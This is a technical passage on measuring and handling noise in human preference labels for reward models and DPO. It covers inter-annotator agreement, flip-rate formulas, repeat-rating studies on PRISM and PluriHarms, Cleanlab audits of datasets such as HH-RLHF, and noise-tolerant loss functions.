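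A third statistic, split-half reliability, measures how stable the averages are. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half. Reliability was about 0.97, which the paper warns is not a ceiling on human performance. Averages can be stable even when individuals often disagree. For example, if 60% of a large group prefers one answer, two large random samples will each give roughly 60%, but two randomly chosen members will agree only 52% of the time.

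### From agreement to a flip rate

The flip rate is the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the one wanted. To estimate it from agreement, suppose that one answer in each pair is the right choice and that every labeler picks the other with probability $e$, independently of everyone else. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

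| Agreement rate | Kappa | Flip rate | Single labels a perfect reward model would match | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 23% | 77% | 13% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 16% | 84% | 7% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 89% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 95% | 1% |

At 73% agreement, about one label in six is wrong ($e \approx 0.16$). A perfect reward model would appear to be wrong 16% of the time, because it would disagree with every mistaken label. A majority vote of three labelers is wrong only when at least two of them err, which has probability $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$, or about 7%.

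Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a check. Their labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 17% and a majority that is wrong 7.5% of the time. If the researchers also erred 17% of the time, the majority should agree with a researcher with probability $0.925 \times 0.83 + 0.075 \times 0.17$, or 78%, compared with the observed 77%.

The formula gives every pair the same flip rate, which can't be right because some pairs are much harder than others. At the opposite extreme, labelers would agree perfectly on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%, which would also produce an agreement rate of 73%. But even a perfect reward model would then match only 73% of single labels, and taking the majority of three labels wouldn't raise agreement with the researchers. Real datasets fall somewhere between these extremes. The rise from 72% to 77% puts this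 one closer to the first extreme than the second, although this is a single check on the pairs that had enough labels.

So with 73% agreement, the best possible accuracy against single labels lies between 73% and 84%. Papers often treat the bottom of this range as the upper limit. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and concludes that its model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. By the same reasoning, the bound could be as high as 83%, which would leave the model a lot of room to improve.

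### When the errors are not independent

Two people may also err at different rates, in which case

$$(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2) = 2A - 1$$

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time, but each group's error rate can't be determined from this figure alone. If both groups erred equally often, each was wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers were wrong 16% of the time, the workers were wrong 31% of the time, and if the researchers were never wrong, the workers were wrong 37% of the time.

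Shared errors do more damage, because the formula counts them as accuracy. Suppose that every labeler prefers a longer but worse answer on a fifth of the pairs, and that labelers also pick the answer they didn't intend 10% of the time, at random. Two labelers will agree on 82% of pairs, and the formula will return a flip rate of 10%. The true rate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9$, or 26%. Taking the majority vote of three labelers only lowers it to 22%. The bias can be detected only by comparison with a judge who doesn't share it, as when Ziegler and colleagues compared their labelers' choices with their own.

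The calculation also fails when people have real differences of opinion. If six people in ten sincerely prefer one answer and four prefer the other, there is no single right label, so a flip rate is undefined.

### Asking the same person twice

A repeat test helps separate instability from lasting differences of opinion. The collector shows labelers the same pair again later, hiding their earlier choices. If labelers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, their disagreement is mostly instability. If they nearly always make the same choice again but still disagree with each other, they are applying different standards or have different fixed habits.

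The two rates can be combined. Let $A$ be the agreement rate between people and $W$ the rate at which people agree with themselves. If slips are random, the rate $S$ at which two people would agree without any slips satisfies

$$2S - 1 = \frac{2A-1}{2W-1}$$

With $A$ at 73% and $W$ at 90%, $S$ is about 79%, so removing the slips would eliminate only about 6 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement.

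In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, and a person who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so these rates can't be used directly in the formula. The researchers then used only the stronger judgments for training and testing.

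*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes annotators who were more consistent with themselves than with each other. They rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reversed order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest, with an alpha of 0.37. Within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, and rating similarity is a different task from stating a preference, but the same design could easily be used for preference data.

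### Unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of instability in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores for single items, not comparisons. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, so their raters should look less stable than people judging ordinary requests.

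Few preference datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental ones. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, then paired similar prompts rated by the same person. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which has no identical prompts. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

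Both rates need careful interpretation. In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, 55% of a far larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same threshold. That rate hardly changes when the threshold moves from 0.6 to 1.0. The larger pool probably matches prompts without requiring the same answer, in which case many of the differences are legitimate.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and for four of those pairs the researchers themselves thought that one prompt deserved a higher harm score. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.

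In a closer analysis of seven pairs of prompts, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. On the three judged equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. These two prompts may not be equivalent, since raters as a group scored the first one 15 points higher. On the other four pairs, 7.9% of ratings put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

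#### The 44 repeated ratings

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the cases by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example, with the same person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
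| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Faulty measurement | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 |

These percentages cover only ratings that changed by at least 15 points, so they don't measure what share of PRISM, or of any other dataset, lacks a real preference. The categories also depend partly on content, because the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about an exchange. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases of generic small talk fell into the first group. Still, whatever the reason, a reward model can't learn a preference from a person who scores the same greeting 10 and 100.

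#### What filtering changes

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether unstable raters affect the final labels. For each person in PluriHarms and each harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of random sets of the same number of their ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people above it. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a team couldn't use these traits to screen raters in advance.

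The paper's main result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The appendix reports that 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) changed verdict when they drew only from the consistent half of the raters, and another 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine both experiments.

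The ratio is also an imperfect measure of reliability. PluriHarms contains mild and severe requests on similar themes, so someone who judges each request by its severity can have a high ratio, while someone who reacts only to the topic will have a low one. The 13-point gap may partly reflect this difference in how raters judge harm. Either way, removing the raters with high ratios makes the labels stricter, so it is a decision about policy as well as data quality.

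#### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model, with separate noise levels for each labeler and item, would not be enough, because the categories call for different remedies. A team should discard a response with no preference behind it, rewrite a question that people misread, and keep a real difference of opinion. They add that these errors won't average out, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. Their argument is weaker for the greetings than for misread questions, because a model with item-level noise would already discount the greetings.

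Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies, but the researchers point out that these persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and subject. They answer objections about cost by arguing that even a small set of repeated items is useful. They accept that human feedback may become less important as training on checkable tasks grows, but note that it is still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. They also concede that nobody has tested whether filtering or weighting labels by these measures produces a better reward model, so the effect on trained models is unknown.

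### Automated audits

A team that can't collect new labels can use software to look for suspicious labels in its existing data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for five well-known datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, then proposed a training method that leaves out suspect labels.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels checked | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
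| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Bai and colleagues collected, and SHP infers preferences from votes on Reddit. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source program based on a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for ordinary classification. The method works as follows:

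1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict labels for the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the items that carry its label. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
3. Count an item as probably mislabeled if its predicted probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If more than one class qualifies, take the most probable.
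4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and flag the most suspicious items.

For example, suppose the classifier gives answers labeled "bad" an average probability of 0.65 of being bad. The method then flags an answer labeled "good" as a likely error if its probability of being bad is 0.70, but not if it is 0.60, even though the classifier still rates "bad" as the more probable label.

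A flag therefore means only that the classifier disagrees with the label, and the classifier may be wrong. If it has learned nothing useful and the two classes are equally common, its predictions will scatter around 0.5, and the method will flag about half the labels however accurate they are. The 47.8% flagged in SHP is close to half. Pan and colleagues don't describe the classifier they used, so it is hard to know how much of that figure is due to label errors.

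The form of the data probably also affects the flagged rate. Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate item with its own label. PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback come with a score for each answer, and their flagged rates are low. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers was preferred, so an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one is labeled "bad". If a classifier predicts "good" for that answer, it is flagged even though the labeler made no mistake.

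The agreement data also suggest that 39% is too high for HH-RLHF. As calculated above, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies a flip rate of at most 37%, and the rate would be that high only if the researchers never erred. A rate between 25% and 31% is more believable, assuming independent errors.

Confident learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. For preferences, it depends heavily on the item, because close pairs are harder to judge. Pan and colleagues make this argument themselves when they criticize earlier methods. Even when labels are more objective, many of those flagged as errors are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had five people review each flagged label in ten standard test sets, or a sample of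 the flagged labels in the two largest. On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% as errors, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips.

A low rate doesn't prove the data is clean either. If labelers consistently favor longer answers, the classifier learns to do the same and doesn't flag those labels. The 1.4% rate for PKU-SafeRLHF shows that its labels are predictable, which is only partial evidence that they are correct.

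### A minimum audit

A team collecting 10,000 comparisons can learn most of what these methods offer for about 10% more labels.

1. **Second opinions.** Send 500 randomly chosen pairs to a second labeler who can't see the first choice. Choosing them at random matters, because a sample of difficult or disputed pairs will exaggerate the noise. With 500 pairs, a measured agreement rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which puts the flip rate between 13% and 19% if errors are independent.
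2. **Repeats.** Show labelers about 500 of their own earlier pairs again, with the answers in reverse order half the time. Someone who always picks the first answer looks perfectly consistent until the order changes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per person. At $0.50 a label, they put the cost of 5% repeats at $250 on a $5,000 job.
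3. **An outside check.** Have the people who wrote the instructions judge 100 of the doubly labeled pairs independently, then discuss the ones on which they differ from the labelers. This is the only step that can reveal a habit the labelers share, and it fails if the researchers share it too.
4. **A test of the automatic flags.** If the team runs a program such as Cleanlab, mix 100 flagged labels with 100 unflagged ones and send them all to fresh labelers. When ordinary agreement is 73%, new labelers will contradict about 27% of perfectly ordinary labels, so the flags are useful only if the rate for flagged labels is clearly higher.

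The team should calculate every rate before removing any data, state how it treated ties, and report close pairs separately from easy ones. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on 65% of comparisons between summaries from a single policy and 80% of the easiest pairs. These figures correspond to flip rates of 23% and 11%, a difference that an average would hide.

Twenty repeated comparisons are enough to catch a labeler who is choosing at random. A rule that flags anyone who repeats 12 or fewer of their 20 choices will catch about 87% of random choosers and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of labelers who normally repeat 85% of their choices. Twenty is too few to rank the remaining labelers, because smaller differences between them are mostly chance.

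Deleting suspect labels is often a mistake. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than removing them, and dropping the workers who agreed least with the others didn't help. A team can mark suspect labels instead of deleting them, then train with and without them and compare the results on pairs that several people have judged.

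## Fitting a model to noisy comparisons

A team that has estimated its flip rate still has to train on labels that contain errors. The harm these errors do depends more on whether they favor one kind of answer than on how many there are.

### What random flips do to reward gaps

Suppose that labelers would prefer the better of two answers with probability $p$, and that random slips then reverse each recorded choice with probability $e$. The better answer's share of the recorded votes is

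$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

A reward model that fits those votes exactly learns the log odds of the recorded share, $\tilde p$. A true reward gap of 2 corresponds to $p = 0.88$. If errors are independent, 73% agreement implies a flip rate of 16%, which lowers the recorded share to 0.76 and the learned gap to 1.15.

| True gap | Learned at 10% flips | Learned at 16% flips | Learned at 30% flips |
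|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.57 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.66 | 0.85 |

The gaps between fitted scores shrink but keep their order. Large gaps shrink most, because even an answer that everyone prefers loses 16% of its recorded votes, so the fitted gap cannot exceed $\ln(0.84/0.16)$, or 1.66.

No single set of scores can match the whole table. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the 16% column gives a gap of 1.15 for each step, which would put A ahead of C by 2.30, but the column gives 1.57 for that pair. The fitted scores can therefore only approximate these gaps. They still rank the answers correctly when all pairs are equally likely to be compared, because flips change each answer's average win share from $w$ to $e + (1-2e)w$, which preserves the Borda ranking.

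In reinforcement learning, a smaller reward gap acts like a larger KL coefficient. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1.15 moves the optimal policy about as far as a gap of 2 does with $\beta = 0.17$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ based on the results will undo much of the shrinkage without knowing it. GRPO also cancels any uniform shrinkage when it rescales rewards within each group.

The lasting effect of random flips is that the team needs more data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that when the model represents the two sides of a preference similarly, the number of comparisons needed grows at least roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. That is 2.2 times as many comparisons at 16% flips as with clean labels, and more than six times as many at 30%.

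### When the order reverses

Noise that depends on the answer can bias the reward model. Suppose raters favor longer answers, so that each extra word adds 0.01 to the log odds of an answer being chosen. The reward model then learns quality plus 0.01 per word, and an answer that is better by 1 but 150 words shorter scores 0.5 lower than its rival. The model fits the votes perfectly, so the training loss looks normal.

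Difficulty in telling close answers apart is much less harmful. Im and Li model it by dividing the true gap between two answers by a number $\omega$ before the labeler chooses. With $\omega = 2$, labelers pick the better answer in a pair with a gap of 2 only 73% of the time instead of 88%. The reward model then learns half of every gap, so the ranking of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same.

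Most of the remedies below need the labels for each kind of pair to be right more often than wrong. When annotators share a strong habit that makes most labels for some kind of pair wrong, no loss function can recover the true order from the comparisons alone.

### Memorizing wrong labels

Training on a pair changes the reward model in proportion to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, the probability the model gave to the response the labeler rejected. Suppose 16% of the labels are flipped in a large group of similar pairs on which everyone would agree, and the reward model's gap on these pairs is already 2. Each correct label pushes the gap up with a weight of 0.12, and each wrong label pushes it down with a weight of 0.88. The wrong labels have the larger total effect ($0.16 \times 0.88 = 0.14$, against $0.84 \times 0.12 = 0.10$), so the gap shrinks until the two effects balance at 1.66.

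That is harmless as long as the model treats the pairs alike. But a large network can lower its loss by recognizing individual pairs from a name or an odd phrase and reversing the score gap for the mislabeled ones. What it learns this way doesn't help on new text and can distort the scores there.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained a reward model built from Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on held-out pairs peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell markedly. They also had GPT-4 relabel the held-out pairs. On the original labels, ordinary training reached a higher peak than the noise-resistant methods they were testing, but this advantage disappeared on GPT-4's labels. When the validation labels come from the same labelers as the training data, a model can score higher by learning those labelers' mistakes.

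The usual precaution against memorizing labels is to train for a single epoch, meaning one pass over the data, as Stiennon and colleagues did. On the first pass, a model can predict a pair's label only from what it has learned on other pairs, but on later passes it can also use what it has memorized about that pair.

They were also stricter about validation labels than about training labels. For each labeler, they found the stated confidence level above which that labeler's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time, and used only validation labels above that level to choose between reward models. This is sensible because random errors in the training data partly cancel, while errors in a small validation set make it harder to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one.

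### Filtering, and why the results conflict

The same researchers found that filtering the training data generally made the reward model less accurate. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a reward model on most of HH-RLHF, measured the size of its gap on every training pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. The table gives the policy's win rates.

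| Starting model | All data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Gains of 5 to 11 points are substantial, but some of the improvement is probably due to chance. The subset results are the best from several subset sizes, while the full dataset was tried only once. With Mistral-7B, a random subset beat the full data by more than 4 points, although throwing data away at random shouldn't help.

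The filter also increased the scale of the rewards. Accuracy on the test labels hardly changed, but the reward models trained on filtered data predicted those labels with more confidence, which means their reward gaps were larger. Larger gaps act like a smaller $\beta$, so some of the gain may come from stronger optimization, which a developer could get by lowering $\beta$ and keeping all the data.

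The theoretical case for the filter is weaker than the experimental evidence. Lin and colleagues argue that if one response is preferred 70% of the time, the pair should count as 0.7 of a vote for that response and 0.3 for the other, whereas a single label counts as a whole vote. They calculate that measuring the true share would take 28 to 97 labels for each closely balanced pair. But the loss is linear in the label, so single votes average out to the right shares over many similar pairs, without anyone measuring the share for each one.

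Their filter ignores the sign of the gap, so it removes close pairs and keeps pairs on which the reward model strongly contradicts the label. Wang and colleagues kept the sign, averaged the gap over ten reward models, and sorted the pairs from strong disagreement with the label to strong agreement. On held-out pairs, GPT-4 chose the same answer as the labeler 16% of the time in the lowest group, 54% in the group nearest zero, and 96% in the highest. A reward model trained only on the lowest fifth of the training pairs did worse than chance, and one trained on the next fifth did no better than chance. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth made those pairs about as useful as ordinary data.

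Removing labels helps when they are wrong more than half the time and otherwise usually loses information, which suggests how to reconcile the studies. The low-confidence labels and less agreeable workers that Stiennon and colleagues left out were probably unreliable, but still right more often than wrong. By the $(1-2e)^2$ rule, a label from someone who errs 30% of the time carries a quarter as much information as one from someone who errs 10% of the time, which is still useful. Wang and colleagues found a group of labels that, if GPT-4 is right, were mostly wrong.

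The condition "if GPT-4 is right" matters because GPT-4 also judged the final policies. The policy trained with the most suspect labels reversed beat ordinary RLHF on 66% of harmful prompts and lost on 10%, but on ordinary requests for help it won and lost 20% each. HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so some labels that seemed wrong about harmlessness may have been correct about helpfulness. Reversing those would have made the data favor caution without making it more accurate.

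### Majorities, soft labels and margins

Taking a majority vote of three labels per pair lowers a 16% flip rate to 7%. By the same $(1-2e)^2$ rule, one pair with a majority label is worth $0.86^2 = 0.74$ of a clean pair, while three pairs with one label each are worth $3 \times 0.68^2 = 1.39$ clean pairs. Single labels on more pairs are therefore nearly twice as informative for training if the errors are random, though majority labels are worth the extra cost for a validation set.

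When a pair does have several votes, the team can train on all of them. Two votes against one is then a soft label of 0.67, and the loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(\text{gap}) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\text{gap})$$

where $q$ is the share of votes for the first answer. The minimum is at $\ln(q/(1-q))$, or 0.69 in this case, so the gap has a finite target. A majority label would discard the dissenting vote and leave the gap free to grow.

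Soft labels can also come from a reward model's own predictions. Wang and colleagues used the logistic function to convert the average gap from their ten reward models into a label, so a pair with an average gap of −2 got a soft label of 0.12 for the recorded winner. This reverses a label when the gap is strongly negative and weakens it when the gap is near zero. With these labels, accuracy stayed stable through training. However, mistakes that the models share can carry over into the new labels.

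Many datasets record how strongly the labeler preferred an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out three common ways to use this:

| Method | Loss for one pair | Example values, strongest preference first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (Llama 2) | $-\log\sigma(\text{gap}-m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled loss (HelpSteer2) | $-m\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
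| Soft label | the soft-label loss above | $q$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

With soft labels, these values set target gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. A margin sets no target, but it requires a larger gap for strong preferences, so a mistaken "significantly better" label does more harm than a mistaken "slightly better" one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, margins improved accuracy but didn't prevent the later decline.

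Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, without a model of how people use the scale, and have to choose again whenever the scale changes. They propose learning thresholds that divide the gap into levels. If "slightly better" covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, a pair with a gap of 1 gets that label with probability $\sigma(0.5) - \sigma(-0.5)$, or 24%. A tie has its own range around zero. On held-out data, the trained models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time. A team could also fit separate thresholds for each vendor in a dataset like HelpSteer3, whose two vendors used the scale differently.

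### Weighting labelers by reliability

If labelers err independently, the best weight for each vote is $\ln((1-e)/e)$, where $e$ is the labeler's error rate. A labeler who errs 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, enough to outvote two labelers who err 30% of the time and get 0.85 each. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each labeler's reliability, infer the most likely true label, and give more weight in training to pairs on which labelers agree. They report better results than widely used RLHF methods.

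The approach requires overlapping labels and assumes that disagreement means error. Someone who consistently likes short answers in a group that likes long ones will look unreliable, so the weighting will give little weight to the labels that could have revealed the group's preference for length. It is safer to estimate reliability from repeated items, or from test questions with clear answers, than from agreement with the majority.

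### Losses that tolerate flips

Some losses have the same minimum with and without random flips, even when nobody knows the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$, where $z$ is the gap in favor of the recorded winner. Flipping a share $e$ of the labels then changes the expected loss to

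$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

With the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the reward of the response labeled better minus the reward of the other, randomly flipped labels only rescale the expected loss and add a constant. The best reward model therefore stays the same for any flip rate below 50%. The ordinary logistic loss lacks this property. The sigmoid loss is also nearly flat when the model strongly contradicts a label. At $z = -4$, a wrong label produces a gradient of magnitude 0.02, compared with 0.98 under the logistic loss.

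Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the correct choice. With 30% of 10,000 training labels flipped and 100 passes over the data, accuracy on clean test pairs was 66% with the logistic loss and 81% with the sigmoid loss. Training for 100 passes gives a model ample opportunity to memorize the data, so the difference should be smaller in a normal reward-model run.

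Symmetric losses recover the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. The researchers prove that a correct order is enough for the optimal policy to improve on the reference model. But finding the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty also requires the size of the gaps, because $e^{r/\beta}$ depends on it.

The researchers' proof allows the flip rate to differ depending on whether the first or the second answer should have won, which covers some kinds of position bias. It doesn't cover flips that depend on the answers' content, and the researchers acknowledge that real errors are more common when two answers are similar.

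In the paper that audits five datasets, Pan and colleagues propose selective matching to address errors that vary from item to item. The algorithm takes labels for single answers and matches them to the reward model's predictions. A match is worse when the two answers' embeddings (vectors that represent their content) are farther apart or when the label differs more from the prediction. The algorithm matches only a set fraction of the data and leaves the examples with the worst matches out of that update. A "bad" label on an answer that closely resembles many "good" ones matches poorly, so the algorithm tends to drop it. The fraction should be about one minus the noise rate, so a team that suspects 20% noise would match 80% of the data.

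After the researchers flipped some training labels, the method reduced squared error on clean test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 earlier methods for noisy labels came close, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. When they used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the policy's safety score rose on three benchmarks, from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268, and from 0.658 to 0.684.

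These tests differ from ordinary preference training. Pan and colleagues converted ratings into "good" and "bad" and trained a small network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model. Those embeddings may already separate good answers from bad. The method also assumes that clean labels agree with those of neighboring examples, so labels that reflect a consistent preference for longer answers would easily pass as clean. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they warn about noise that resembles a real pattern.

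### Why DPO has no stopping point

DPO puts the policy in the place of the reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the formula for one answer is subtracted from the formula for the other. What remains is the implicit gap

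$$h = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]$$

and DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(h)$. This loss falls as $h$ grows, however large $h$ already is. Seven votes against three would hold the gap at 0.85, but most pairs have a single label with nothing to oppose it, and then the best value of $h$ is infinite. One careless click has the same limit as a unanimous verdict.

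A reward model trained on that click has the same problem, but the KL penalty still restrains the policy in the next stage. In DPO, $\beta$ only sets how far the policy must move to produce a given gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2.2 requires a shift of 22 nats, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 3.6 billion. In practice, stopping early limits the damage.

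Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In Im and Li's notation the loss is $(h - \tfrac12)^2$, where $h$ is $\beta$ times the change from the reference model in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss for a single label is smallest at $h = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a change of 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 150. If flips reverse a share $e$ of otherwise unanimous votes, the target for $h$ becomes $\tfrac12(1-2e)$, or 0.4 at a 10% flip rate.

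The finite target protects against a stray label, but it is the same whether the preferred answer is slightly or vastly better. It also doesn't by itself make the policy better at ranking answers. Im and Li trained models with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops at a gap of 1. As they flipped more labels, accuracy declined in much the same pattern under all three methods.

### Label smoothing and noise correction

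If a team knows roughly how many labels are wrong, it can put that rate $\varepsilon$ into the DPO loss. Writing $\ell(h)$ for $-\log\sigma(h)$, label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, uses

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)$$

This treats every label as a vote of 90% to 10% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the gap stops at $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) subtract the second term instead and rescale:

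$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss exactly equals the loss on clean labels. For many similar pairs with a true gap of 2 and 10% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO would settle at a gap of 1.42. Smoothing in effect adds a second round of flips and settles at 1.07, while the corrected loss settles at 2.

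For a single label, the comparison reverses. The corrected loss has no lower bound, so it keeps pushing the policy toward the label even when the policy already agrees with it completely. Wrong labels on other pairs are supposed to counteract this push, but they don't if the policy can memorize each pair separately.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. Their loss is $-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big)$, where $p = \sigma(h)$ is the policy's implied probability for the recorded choice. A small model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the answers' lengths, how probable the policy finds them, and their implicit rewards. The table shows how strongly one label pulls on the policy under each loss when the assumed flip rate is 10%. (The sigmoid loss doesn't use a rate.)

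| Loss | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% | $p$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Chowdhury's corrected loss | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
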